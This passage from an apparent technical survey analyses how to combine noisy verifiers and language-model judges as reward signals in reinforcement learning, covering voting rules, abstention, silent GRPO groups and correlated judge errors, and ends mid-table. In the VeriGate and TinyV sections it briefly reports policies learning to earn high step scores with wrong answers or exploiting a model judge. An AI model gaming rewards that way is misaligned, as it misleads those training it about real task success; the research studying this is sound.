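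The split is even because Lin and colleagues left out tasks that no agent completed and tasks that nearly all agents completed. Across all of OSWorld, the agents succeeded between 25.9% and 50.8% of the time, and precision would be lower on that mix of successes and failures.

### A strict prompt and a lenient one

The judges were vision-language models, which read screenshots as well as text. Lin and colleagues gave each model two prompts from earlier projects, ZeroGUI and SEAgent. Under ZeroGUI's prompt, the judge decides whether the task was complete in the final screenshot. SEAgent's prompt also requires the judge to list redundant steps, find the first error and suggest what the agent should have done, and to count skipped inputs and wrong clicks as errors. Lin and colleagues describe SEAgent's prompt as the stricter one.

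The counts below follow from the published percentages.

| Judge | Prompt | Successes passed (of 139) | Failures passed (of 133) | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5V | Lenient | 129 | 39 | 76.8% | 0.63 |
| GLM-4.5V | Strict | 107 | 22 | 82.9% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Lenient | 112 | 46 | 70.9% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Strict | 96 | 24 | 80.0% | 0.51 |

With GLM-4.5V, the strict prompt removed 17 false positives and added 22 false negatives. This is the same kind of trade-off as raising k in a k-of-n rule, but it needs no extra judges. Lin and colleagues conclude that prompts mostly trade one kind of error for the other and do little for overall performance.

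The results don't fit that description for every model. The larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B did clearly better with the strict prompt, which cut its false-positive rate by 12.7 percentage points and its recall by only 1.4. GUI-OWL-7B, a small model trained for computer use, became slightly more lenient with the strict prompt.

### Majority and all-must-pass

The three judges on the main panel were GLM-4.5V with each of the two prompts and Qwen2.5-VL-32B with the strict one. The published results for the different voting rules are enough to work out how many judges passed each attempt.

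| Judges that passed the attempt | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 79 | 9 |
| 2 | 41 | 18 |
| 1 | 13 | 22 |
| 0 | 6 | 84 |

A majority vote rewards the attempts in the first two rows, and all-must-pass rewards only those in the first.

| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge by J (GLM-4.5V, lenient) | 92.8% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 0.63 |
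| Majority | 86.3% | 20.3% | 81.6% | 0.66 |
| All must pass | 56.8% | 6.8% | 89.8% | 0.50 |

Majority has a higher J than all-must-pass but lower precision, as with three independent verifiers. Switching from majority to all-must-pass removes 18 false rewards and 41 true ones. The difference in J is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The majority's lead over the best single judge is much less certain. The two disagreed on 27 attempts, and the majority was right on 15, about what chance would give. GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt also had higher precision than the majority. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, tested 27 judges on 1,019 human-labelled attempts and found a similarly small gain. A majority of the top three beat the best single judge by about one percentage point, at several times the cost.

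Shared errors explain much of this. If the three judges in CUARewardBench had erred independently at their own rates, all three would have passed about 1 of the 133 failures instead of 9. A majority would have passed about 15 failures instead of 27, and its J would have been 0.79. All-must-pass would have had a J of 0.49, almost the same as its actual 0.50, because the overlap in errors also raised the number of successes that all three judges passed, from an expected 69 to 79.

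Some overlap is unsurprising because two of the three judges are the same model. But the two strict judges are different models, and both passed the same 9 failures, compared with about 4 expected if their errors were independent.

On these attempts, a unanimous pass multiplies the odds of success by (79/139)/(9/133), or 8.4, while a 2-to-1 vote to pass multiplies them by only 2.2. Three passes from the independent verifiers in the earlier example multiplied the odds by 64.

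If both kinds of error are equally harmful, all-must-pass is therefore the better rule when the agent succeeds between about 11% and 31% of the time, and majority is better between about 31% and 64%. Below 11%, even an attempt that all three judges pass is more likely to be a failure than a success. These limits assume that the judges' error rates would be the same on a different agent's attempts, which may not be true.

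### Two-judge majorities that are really all-must-pass

Lin and colleagues criticise majority voting because, in their results, it raised precision but made the fail verdicts less reliable. However, their example uses only the two strict judges and counts a 1-to-1 split as a fail, so an attempt passes only if both judges pass it, which is the unanimity rule.

When GLM-4.5V judged alone with the strict prompt, 77.6% of its fail verdicts were right. Adding Qwen2.5-VL-32B as a second judge lowered that share to 68.5%, because either judge could veto a good attempt. A majority vote among three judges raised it to 84.8%, while precision fell slightly, from 82.9% to 81.6%. So the criticism applies to unanimity, but the three-judge result doesn't support it for majority voting.

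The other pair was two runs of GLM-4.5V with the strict prompt. The runs disagreed on 40 of the 272 attempts. A single run gave 22 false positives, and requiring both runs to pass an attempt left 17. As in ZeroGUI, running the same judge again removed few false positives.

A lenient judge also adds little as a veto. The two strict judges passed 9 failures between them, and the lenient judge passed all 9 too, so adding it to the all-must-pass rule removed no false positives. It did cause the rule to reject three more successes.

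### Giving no verdict on a split vote

Lin and colleagues propose a third option, which they call strict unanimous voting. An attempt passes if every judge passes it and fails if every judge fails it. If the judges disagree, the attempt gets no verdict.

With the three-judge panel, the rule passes 88 attempts and fails 90, so it decides 178 of the 272, or 65%. These decisions include 9 false positives and 6 false negatives. Of the 94 attempts it leaves undecided, 54 were successes and 40 were failures.

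Strict unanimous voting passes exactly the same attempts as all-must-pass, so precision stays at 89.8%, with the same 9 false positives. Only the fail verdicts improve. All-must-pass fails 184 attempts, and 60 of them, about a third, are successes. Strict unanimous voting wrongly fails only 6 successes, 7% of its 90 fail verdicts. The 2026 conference version of *CUARewardBench* revises precision from 89.8% to 88.0% and the share of fail verdicts that are right from 93.3% to 95.3%.

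Abstaining discards some information, since a majority vote would have been right on 63 of the 94 undecided attempts, or 67%. Sun and colleagues found that on 99% of attempts at least one judge in their pool gave the right verdict, but there is no way to tell from the votes which judge to trust. They suggest replacing hard votes with rewards weighted by confidence, but don't test this.

### Training with undecided attempts

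In GRPO, a failed attempt and an undecided one can have different effects. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts. The judges all pass two, all fail three, and split on the other three. Under all-must-pass, the split attempts get a reward of 0. As in the earlier group of eight, the two passing attempts have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58, so training makes the split attempts less likely even if some were successes.

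If the trainer drops the split attempts, it computes the mean and standard deviation from the remaining five. The passing attempts then have an advantage of +1.22 and the failing attempts have −0.82, while the split attempts have no effect on the policy.

Dropping the attempts that judges split on can also leave a group with no difference in rewards. If two attempts pass and the judges split on the other six, all-must-pass gives the two a different reward from the six. Without the six, only two equal rewards remain, and GRPO learns nothing from the group.

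Trainers already discard data for other reasons. Gupta and Joshi mention DAPO, which filters out silent groups, and masking, which excludes from the update any response that exceeds the length limit. Masking helps when the limit is short but not when it is long, so dropping uncertain cases isn't always an improvement.

A trainer could instead give undecided cases a fallback reward. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared several such rewards on mathematics problems. The policy writes eight responses, and a separate system tries to prove the most common final answer in Lean, a proof-checking language. If the proof succeeds, every response with that answer gets a reward of 1. If it fails, the answer may be wrong or the system may have missed a valid proof, so all eight responses are undecided.

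The table averages the results for three models on nine benchmarks of mathematics, coding and general ability.

| Reward when there is no proof | Average score |
|---|---|
| ResZero, the method that Chen and colleagues propose | 37.1 |
| Zero for every response | 35.8 |
| Reward a randomly chosen answer | 31.7 |
| Reward the most common answer | 31.0 |

Giving every response in a group a reward of zero has the same effect as dropping the group. This scored about 1.3 points below ResZero, while rewarding an unproved answer scored more than 5 points below. When the most common answer is wrong, rewarding it makes the policy produce it even more often.

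ResZero penalises the most common answer and redistributes reward among the others according to how often each appears. In an example from the paper, four responses give the unproved answer and get −0.025 each, three give a second answer and get about +0.108 each, and one gives a third answer and gets −0.225. The rewards sum to zero but are not all equal, so GRPO can still use them to compare the responses.

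This method would be hard to use for computer-use agents because it needs final answers that a program can match and count, while an attempt at a computer task ends with open windows and changed files. The poor result for rewarding the most common answer doesn't carry over directly to a majority of judges, because the votes in *JURY-RL* come from the policy's own responses.

### Which attempts the filter discards

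Lin and colleagues argue that reliable rewards matter more than the number of usable attempts, because a trainer can make up for discarded attempts by sampling more. At the rate in their benchmark, getting 272 decided attempts would take about 416 samples. But if the judges split more often on certain kinds of task, those tasks will be underrepresented even with extra sampling.

In the October 2025 version of the paper, Lin and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't tested the method in a reinforcement-learning run. They also said the discarded attempts might be a biased sample and might include some of the most valuable training examples.

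Their results for individual programs give this worry some support. The judges split on 10 of the 17 successful attempts in the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc and 7 of the 12 in the word processor LibreOffice Writer, but on only 4 of the 16 in the Chrome browser. An agent trained only on attempts where the judges agreed would therefore get fewer rewards for good spreadsheet work than for good browsing. The numbers are small, so the gap could partly be due to chance.

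Unanimous passes were also less reliable in Writer. All three judges passed seven Writer attempts, but three of those were failures, and they made up a third of the panel's false positives. More sampling wouldn't correct this, because it would produce more of the same false rewards.

Sun and colleagues used a similar filter to build training data for a new judge model. They kept the roughly 85% of attempts on which strong judges were nearly unanimous and discarded the rest as ambiguous. The larger of the two judges they trained still did fairly well on a set of hard cases, mostly attempts on which human annotators had disagreed. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was 64.3%, compared with 69.7% for the best existing judge. This is mild evidence that a model can learn to handle ambiguous cases without training on them. But a second stage of training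 targeted false positives directly, and learning to judge attempts differs from learning to do the tasks.

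## Adding a second check that must also pass: fewer false rewards and fewer rewards

A trainer with one noisy verifier can add a second check and reward a response only if both pass it. Budianu and Bejar studied this combination in *MaxRL with Imperfect Reward Signals on Countdown*, a 2026 student report for Stanford's course CS224R. In Countdown, a model has to reach a target number by combining given numbers with basic arithmetic. A program can check the answer exactly, so Budianu and Bejar made the program noisy by flipping some of its verdicts at random. The second check was a language model that read the equation and answered yes or no.

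### From p to pq

Suppose the noisy verifier passes an incorrect response with probability p and the judge passes it with probability q. If their errors are independent, both pass it with probability pq. With p = q = 0.1, the false-positive rate falls from 10% to 1%. Budianu and Bejar also give a formula for checks that share errors:

false-positive rate = ρp + (1 − ρ)pq

Here ρ is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judge passes every incorrect response that the verifier passes. At ρ = 0.5 the combined false positive rate is 5.5%, so the judge still passes more than half of the verifier's false positives.

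Correct responses also have to pass both checks. If each check independently fails 10% of them, the true-positive rate falls from 0.90 to 0.81. J stays at 0.80, since it is 0.90 − 0.10 with one check and 0.81 − 0.01 with two. J is unchanged whenever both checks err independently at the same rate e on correct and incorrect responses, because J with two checks is then (1 − e)² − e² = 1 − 2e, the same as with one. In that case, the second check lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate by the same amount.

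For independent checks with other error rates, adding the second one raises J only if

f₁(1 − f₂) > t₁(1 − t₂)

where f₁ and t₁ are the first check's false-positive and true-positive rates, and f₂ and t₂ are the second's. The left side is the drop in the false-positive rate, and the right side is the drop in the true-positive rate.

### What the student report measured

Budianu and Bejar trained with MaxRL, which gives rare successes more weight than GRPO does. A lone pass among 16 responses gets an advantage of +15 under MaxRL and about +3.9 under GRPO, so a lone false positive does more damage under MaxRL. They replayed 16 recorded responses to each of 50 prompts, flipped 10% of the verdicts, and measured how much of MaxRL's training weight went to incorrect responses.

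| Second check | Share of training weight on incorrect responses |
|---|---|
| None | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.4% |
| Simulated judge with a 10% error rate | 4.0% |

The real judge passed 25.5% of the incorrect answers and failed about 6% of the correct ones. By the formulas above, adding it as a second check lowers the false-positive rate from 10% to 2.6% and raises J from 0.80 to 0.82.

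The gate helped most on prompts that the model couldn't solve at all. With 16 incorrect responses and a 10% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false reward is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or 81%. Budianu and Bejar measured 80% without the judge and 31% with it.

This experiment doesn't show whether two real verifiers would err independently. The first verifier's errors were random flips, so they could coincide with the judge's errors only by chance. A real checker and a real judge might both accept the same kind of wrong answer.

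The replay also involved no training. Budianu and Bejar never trained a language model with the second check, but they did train a toy policy that chose among 12 possible answers to each of 48 prompts. The table shows how often the policy answered correctly. RLOO is a related training method that doesn't magnify rare successes.

| Share of verdicts flipped | MaxRL | MaxRL with a simulated second check | RLOO |
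|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.665 | 0.641 | 0.891 |
| 10% | 0.455 | 0.591 | 0.827 |
| 20% | 0.253 | 0.536 | 0.696 |

With clean verdicts, the second check lowered the score slightly. At 10% noise, it recovered most of the score lost to noise, but this benefit shrank as the two checks shared more errors, and at ρ = 1 the score was back to 0.455. Without a second check, RLOO lost only 0.064 at 10% noise, which suggests that MaxRL's weighting caused much of the damage. GRPO magnifies rare successes less than MaxRL does, and would probably gain less from the second check.

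In the report's language-model runs, flipping 10% of verdicts cut first-attempt accuracy from 51.3% to 29.8%. Giving groups with few passes less weight early in training raised it to 41.9%, again without a second verifier. Each figure comes from a single run.

### Different requirements and repeated opinions

Both checks in the Countdown project test whether the equation is right, whereas a program's unit tests each check something different. Each MBPP exercise in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* has three tests, and a program counts as fully successful only if it passes all of them. A majority vote among tests would make no sense, because a program that fails one valid test is wrong even if it passes the others.

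Adding a valid test can remove false positives without rejecting any correct program, but an invalid test can reject correct programs. Gupta and Joshi report an audit in which 61.9% of the tests that language models wrote to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution.

A trainer can add tests to only some of the tasks. In Zhang's experiments, false positives were concentrated on tasks that an audit of 16 sample programs per task could identify before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the false rewards that the audit predicted.

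When two model judges assess the same requirement, either judge's fail may be wrong, and the designer can choose how many passes to require. A task can also have several requirements, each checked by several verifiers. Suppose a response has to meet three requirements, and three independent verifiers check each one. Each verifier passes a requirement 80% of the time if the response meets it and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

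| Rule | Correct responses passed | Responses passed that fail one requirement |
|---|---|---|
| All nine verdicts must pass | 13% | 0.2% |
| A majority must pass each requirement | 72% | 8% |

Under the majority rule in the second row, a response must still meet every requirement, but one mistaken verifier can't reject it alone.

Mathematical proofs fall between the two situations. One invalid step makes a proof wrong, and different readings may find different errors. In pessimistic verification, a grader therefore reads a proof several times and rejects it if any reading finds an error. Suppose each reading detects 60% of flawed proofs and wrongly reports an error in 5% of sound ones. With four independent readings, the grader would pass under 3% of flawed proofs, compared with 40% for one reading, and still pass 81% of sound ones. If the false-alarm rate were 20%, it would pass only 41%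 of sound proofs. A reported error also identifies a particular step, so another check can confirm the error before the grader rejects the proof.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) used the all-must-pass rule to label data. They re-examined 226,000 mathematical responses that a rule-based checker had failed, and counted a response as correct only if two language models both judged it correct. Of these responses, 87,000 (38.5%) passed both models. The researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found that 199 were correct. The two models probably missed some correct responses, so the true share of correct responses may be higher.

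### How often a group gets no reward

In training, strictness has a further cost because GRPO learns only from differences within a group. If each response passes with probability x, a group of G responses is silent, meaning that every response gets the same reward, with probability

xᴳ + (1 − x)ᴳ

On hard prompts, nearly all silent groups (those whose responses all get the same reward) are groups in which every response fails. In the three-verifier example with 10% of responses correct, the probability x that a response is rewarded is 0.26 with one verifier, 0.183 with majority voting and 0.058 when all three verifiers must pass it. The table divides groups of eight responses by the rewards they contain.

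| Rule | No reward | Only false rewards | At least one true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 9% | 42% | 49% |
| Majority | 20% | 27% | 53% |
| All must pass | 62% | 4% | 34% |
| A perfect verifier | 43% | 0% | 57% |

A single verifier leaves few groups without a reward, mainly because it gives false rewards. Even a perfect verifier would leave 43% of groups without one, because that many contain no correct response. Requiring every verifier to pass a response nearly eliminates groups with only false rewards, but fewer groups then contain a true reward. About a third of the groups left without a reward under this rule include a correct response that a verifier rejected.

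Larger groups go unrewarded less often. With 64 responses per prompt, as in ZeroGUI, only about 2% of groups go unrewarded under all-must-pass. All-must-pass would need about 27 responses per group to match the 20% that majority voting reaches with eight. Sampling more responses takes more computation per prompt, especially when each attempt involves dozens of actions on a computer.

Many real prompts are much harder than the example. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) measured how many prompts earned no reward from a rule-based checker before and after one pass through the training data.

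| Model | Problem set | Before training | After one pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 45.6% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DAPO-MATH | 82.9% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH | 41.7% | 39.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DAPO-MATH | 79.2% | 77.5% |

A stricter rule can only increase these shares. Early in one training run by Xu and colleagues, the rule-based checker found no correct response for 50% of prompts, but the share was 35% when language models labeled the responses. The checker's false negatives therefore accounted for nearly a third of the groups that received no reward.

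### Discarding silent groups or learning from them

DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples others to replace them. This keeps each training batch full but requires more sampling. In the three-verifier example, collecting 100 usable groups would require sampling about 110 groups with one verifier, 125 with majority and 262 with all-must-pass. Of the 100 groups kept, about 47 would contain only false rewards with one verifier, compared with about 34 with majority and 10 with all-must-pass.

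Filtering also changes which prompts the policy learns from. Under all-must-pass, filtering keeps 91% of groups on prompts the policy gets right half the time, but only 38% on prompts it gets right 10% of the time. The strict rule therefore most often removes hard prompts from training, where it is most useful for keeping out false rewards.

Leaving silent groups in the batch can also be harmful. Many trainers add a penalty for moving away from the original model. Agrawal and colleagues point out that this penalty still applies when all the rewards in a group are equal, so a silent group can pull the policy back towards the original model.

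VeriGate is designed to learn from groups in which every response fails. If a group has both passing and failing responses, it uses ordinary GRPO. If all fail, it uses a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. The value of a step is its own score plus the scores of all later steps, and VeriGate compares these sums across the whole group.

For example, suppose one failed response has three steps scoring 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has two scoring 0.4 and 0.3. Adding each step's score to the scores of the steps after it gives 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the first response and 0.7 and 0.3 for the second. Subtracting the mean of these sums, 0.76, and dividing by their standard deviation, 0.59, gives advantages of about +1.76, +0.24 and −1.11 for the first response and −0.10 and −0.78 for the second. Training would make the first response's promising opening more likely and its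 bad last step less likely, although both belong to the same wrong answer. However, when all scores are positive, early steps and longer solutions get higher sums simply because more scores are added.

Agrawal and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with several methods. The table averages its scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Training method | Average score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
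| DAPO | 24.6 |
| Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation | 26.6 |
| Step scores replace the verifier on every prompt | 10.0 |
| Step scores combined into one reward, used only when all responses fail | 26.7 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Agrawal and colleagues report that VeriGate improves on GRPO by about 20%, which is an average of the relative improvements on each benchmark. The absolute gain is 3.0 points, and about two thirds of that comes from one benchmark, AMC. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gain was 1.6 points. Dr. GRPO, which doesn't use step scores, came within 1.2 points of VeriGate.

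Using step scores everywhere, rather than only when the verifier fails every response, makes a much larger difference. When step scores replaced the verifier, the policy learned to earn high scores with wrong answers. Combining VeriGate with a strict panel would bring back some of this risk. In the three-verifier example, step scores would be used in about three times as many groups under all-must-pass as under majority.

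### What each error costs during training

Rad and colleagues model how fast a policy improves on a prompt. If w is the share of its responses that are wrong, their equation for the simplest case is

rate of change of w = −η × (J/σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The last factor makes learning slow when nearly every response is wrong or nearly every one is right. A lower J slows it further, and Rad and colleagues estimate that a verifier with J = 0.5 needs about twice as much training as a perfect one. As long as J is positive, the model predicts that the policy eventually reaches the same accuracy.

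At equal J, the kind of error matters because it changes σ. In the experiments at J = 0.3, the model started at 12.8% and ended at 16.0% with false negatives and 14.6% with false positives. The verifier with false negatives failed 70% of correct programs and passed no incorrect ones. It gave few rewards, so σ was about 0.19 at the start and the advantage gap J/σ was 1.56. The verifier with false positives passed every correct program and 70% of incorrect ones, so σ at the start was 0.44 and the gap was 0.68.

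These gaps again apply to large groups. With the groups of eight that Rad and colleagues used, 73% would be silent at the start with the strict verifier and 9% with the lenient one. Counting silent groups as zero narrows the gaps to about 0.75 for the strict verifier and 0.60 for the lenient one. The strict verifier still has the advantage, which agrees with the direction of the result. This calculation assumes that all prompts are equally hard, but real prompts vary in difficulty.

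By the large-group formula, the advantage reverses when the policy gets more than half of its responses right. Rad and colleagues derive that, late in training, the share of wrong responses shrinks in proportion to 1/t if the verifier fails some correct responses, where t is training time, and much faster, in proportion to 1/t², if it never does. Random failures among correct responses slow the decline because they keep σ from shrinking, so the few remaining wrong responses stand out less. Rad and colleagues cite their experimental result as support for this prediction, but the verifier with no false negatives, which the prediction favours, did worse in their experiment. Their runs also ended at low accuracy, so they provide little evidence about late training.

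Another experiment casts doubt on the claim that noise only slows learning. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* trained two small models on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with both kinds of error. Sampling many more responses per prompt didn't close the gap in accuracy. This suggests that a trainer can't rely on extra computation to make up for a poor verifier, although the experiment didn't directly test unlimited training time.

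Gupta and Joshi cite *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* for the advice to put precision first, but the paper's revised text no longer supports it. For each group, the experiment behind the comparison randomly decided whether to fail every correct test result and, separately, whether to pass every incorrect one. Either error alone makes all the rewards in the group equal, so the group provides no training signal. If both errors occur, the rewards are reversed.

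With a false-negative rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the rewards are unchanged in 47.5% of groups, reversed in 2.5% and the same for every response in 50%. Swapping the two rates gives the same percentages. The best scores in the two runs were 0.896 and 0.878, but with this design the difference can't be attributed to the kind of error. A second judge's errors would affect individual responses instead of whole groups. In the same work, flipping the rewards for 10% of individual responses lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while flipping them for 10% of whole groups lowered it only to 0.891.

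The paper's test of two real judges fits the precision-first advice better. Training reached 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Both judges passed more than 90% of correct results, but the smaller one had lower precision. However, each judge was used in only one training run. Each also assessed a different policy's programs, so a worse policy could itself have lowered the smaller judge's precision.

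### Why the advice differs

Xu and colleagues recommend correcting false negatives, which is the opposite of adding a veto. Their system, TinyV, works like the hybrid verifier of Huang and colleagues, with a small language model as the second checker. Gupta and Joshi report that this raised average scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer.

The recommendations are based on different verifiers. A rule-based mathematics checker passes very few wrong answers, so a second check that must also pass would have almost none to remove. In Xu and colleagues' training runs, the checker wrongly failed about 20% of responses on average, so rechecking failed responses could help much more. Budianu and Bejar, by contrast, added false positives on purpose and used a training method that magnifies them.

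Tests of the rule-based checker and the model judge on MATH-500 show that a second model can do harm in either role. The last two rows of the table combine the checker and the judge, assuming that their errors on correct responses are independent.

| Rule | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker alone | 0.896 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Model judge alone | 0.838 | 0.336 | 0.50 |
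| Both must pass | 0.751 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Either may pass | 0.983 | 0.336 | 0.65 |

Requiring both checks to pass gains nothing, because there were no false positives to remove. Accepting a pass from either recovers most of the false negatives but also accepts a third of the incorrect responses. The recheck would raise J only if a judge with the same true-positive rate passed fewer than about 9% of incorrect responses. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported, so it is unclear how much of its gain would remain if the policy learned to exploit the second model.

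## Nine judges worth two votes: measuring correlated errors

Many of the calculations so far assume that verifiers err independently, but the panels that researchers tested repeatedly fell short of that. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured the shortfall for a panel of nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.

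Each item in the main dataset, MNLI, is a pair of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli drew 1,000 items from it and 1,000 from each of two similar datasets. For every item, 100 people had chosen a label, and their most common choice counted as the right answer.

On MNLI, the individual judges were wrong on 28% to 36% of the items. A majority vote of all nine was right on 72.0%, while the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%.

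### From correlation to a number of votes

Each judge's record is a row of numbers, with 1 for an item it got wrong and 0 for an item it got right. The correlation between two such rows, φ, is 0 if the judges err independently and 1 if they get exactly the same items wrong. φ averaged 0.391 over the 36 pairs of judges. Two judges who are each wrong on a third of the items would both be wrong on 11% of them if their errors were independent, and on about 20% if φ were 0.391.

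The share of judges that are wrong on an item is the average of k such numbers. If each has variance σ², the variance of the average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)φσ²] / k² = σ² × [1 + (k − 1)φ] / k

For n independent judges, the variance would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n = k / [1 + (k − 1)φ]

For this panel, the formula gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. Leslie Kish introduced it for survey samples in 1965, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the same expression for judges that give numerical scores.

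As k grows, n approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so a hundred more judges with the same average correlation would add less than half a vote. Groups of five judges drawn from the nine were already worth 1.96 votes on average.

The formula describes how much an average of votes varies, which differs slightly from how often a majority is right, but here the two measures roughly agree. The average judge was right 67.5% of the time, and a majority of three independent judges of that quality would be right about 75% of the time. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, which is between the figures for one judge and three.

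Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number of votes between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. Using models from different companies helped little. Pairs from the same company had a φ of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60.

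### What independent judges would have scored

To measure how much this dependence hurt the combined vote, Kohli simulated the same judges voting independently. The simulation uses tables showing how often each judge gives each label when a given label is correct. Each judge has separate tables for easy, medium and hard items, with difficulty measured by how much the human annotators disagreed. For every item, the simulation draws the nine judges' votes independently from these tables and takes the most common label. It repeats this 10,000 times.

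The last row of the results is for RewardBench, where a judge picks the better of two responses. RewardBench's correct answers don't come from 100 annotators.

| Dataset | Panel | Best single judge | Simulated independent panel | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% | 1.99 |

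The 22-point gap on MNLI overstates what a panel of pass/fail verifiers would lose. MNLI has three labels, so wrong votes can split between two answers, and the right answer can win with four votes out of nine. If the right answer needed at least five, nine independent judges with 67.5% accuracy would be right about 87% of the time. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, which offer only two choices, the gaps are about 7 points.

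Some items are harder than others, so the judges could all get them wrong even if nothing else linked their errors. The difficulty levels in the simulation are meant to account for this, and they explained only 6.8% of the gap on MNLI. But they reflect only the difficulty that people notice, so an item that is easy for people but hard for language models counts as easy.

The votes were also far more lopsided than independent judges would be expected to produce. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where Kohli expected fewer than one if their errors were independent. They chose the same label on 319 items, and that label was right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same accuracy would have been right in about 99.99% of such cases.

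Some of those 51 failures are debatable, because on 22 of them fewer than half of the annotators had chosen the "right" answer. But the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation.

### What a shared error does to each rule

Correlation hurts the two voting rules very differently. Take the three verifiers from the earlier example, each with a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. Now suppose that 5% of incorrect responses fool every verifier. To keep each verifier's overall false-positive rate at 0.2, its rate on the remaining incorrect responses has to be (0.20 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.158. All three then pass an incorrect response with probability

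0.05 + 0.95 × 0.158³ ≈ 0.054

As before, the precision figures assume that 10% of responses are correct.

| Rule | False-positive rate, independent | False-positive rate, 5% shared | Precision, independent | Precision, 5% shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 10.4% | 11.4% | 49% | 47% |
| All must pass | 0.8% | 5.4% | 88% | 51% |

Correlation between the verifiers' errors leaves each verifier's own error rate unchanged, but the all-must-pass rule lets through almost seven times as many incorrect responses. Of 1,000 incorrect responses, the number that all three verifiers pass rises from 8 to 54, while the number that exactly two pass falls from 96 to 60. Majority voting rewards both groups, so the number it lets through rises only from 104 to 114.

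This also narrows the range in which unanimity is worth using. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, all-must-pass is the best rule for independent verifiers when between 1.5% and 20% of responses are correct. With the shared error, that range shrinks to about 9.5% to 13.5%. Below that range, even a unanimous pass is more likely to be wrong than right.

The example assumes that errors on correct responses are independent. If the verifiers also share some of those errors, the all-must-pass rule regains a little of the performance it lost, as it did with the three judges in *CUARewardBench*. Suppose 5% of correct responses fail every verifier while each verifier's overall true-positive rate stays at 0.8. The rule's true-positive rate rises from 0.512 to 0.567, and its J is about the same as with independent errors.

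Adding verifiers can't push either rule's false-positive rate below 5%, since every new verifier also passes the shared 5%.

| Verifiers | Majority: false-positive rate | Majority: precision | All must pass: false-positive rate | All must pass: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11.4% | 47% | 5.4% | 51% |
| 5 | 7.9% | 57% | 5.0% | 42% |
| 7 | 6.4% | 63% | 5.0% | 32% |
| 11 | 5.3% | 67% | 5.0% | 16% |

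With independent verifiers, a larger unanimous panel always had higher precision. Here precision falls as the panel grows, because each added verifier rejects more correct responses but removes almost no further false positives.

The floor is hard only because the shared error fools every verifier every time. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models nine voters with a weaker assumption, that a shared failure changes each voter's error rate without making all of them wrong. If the deceptive 5% fooled each verifier 90% of the time, requiring eleven verifiers to agree unanimously would lower the false-positive rate to about 1.6%, but would still pass only 9% of correct responses. Majority voting would leave the false-positive rate at about 5%.

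Li and Hai (2026) point out in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when judges' errors are more correlated on bad cases than on good ones. With five verifiers in the example above, a 5-to-0 vote multiplies the odds that a response is correct by about 6.5, but a 4-to-1 vote multiplies them by about 165. This is because almost every incorrect response that gets at least four passes is a deceptive one, and those get all five. Real judges are less extreme, and in Kohli's data unanimous votes were right more often than 8-to-1 votes (90.9% against 78.7%).

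### Why pairwise correlation hides joint failure

The false-positive rate of the all-must-pass rule is the share of incorrect responses that every verifier passes. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that for three or more models, this rate cannot be estimated from φ, which is calculated from pairs. Two sets of models can have the same individual error rates and the same correlation in every pair, but differ in how often all their models err together.

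Two made-up panels show why. Each has three verifiers that judge 1,000 incorrect responses. In both panels, every verifier passes 200 of them, and every pair passes 80 of the same responses.

| Incorrect responses passed by | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
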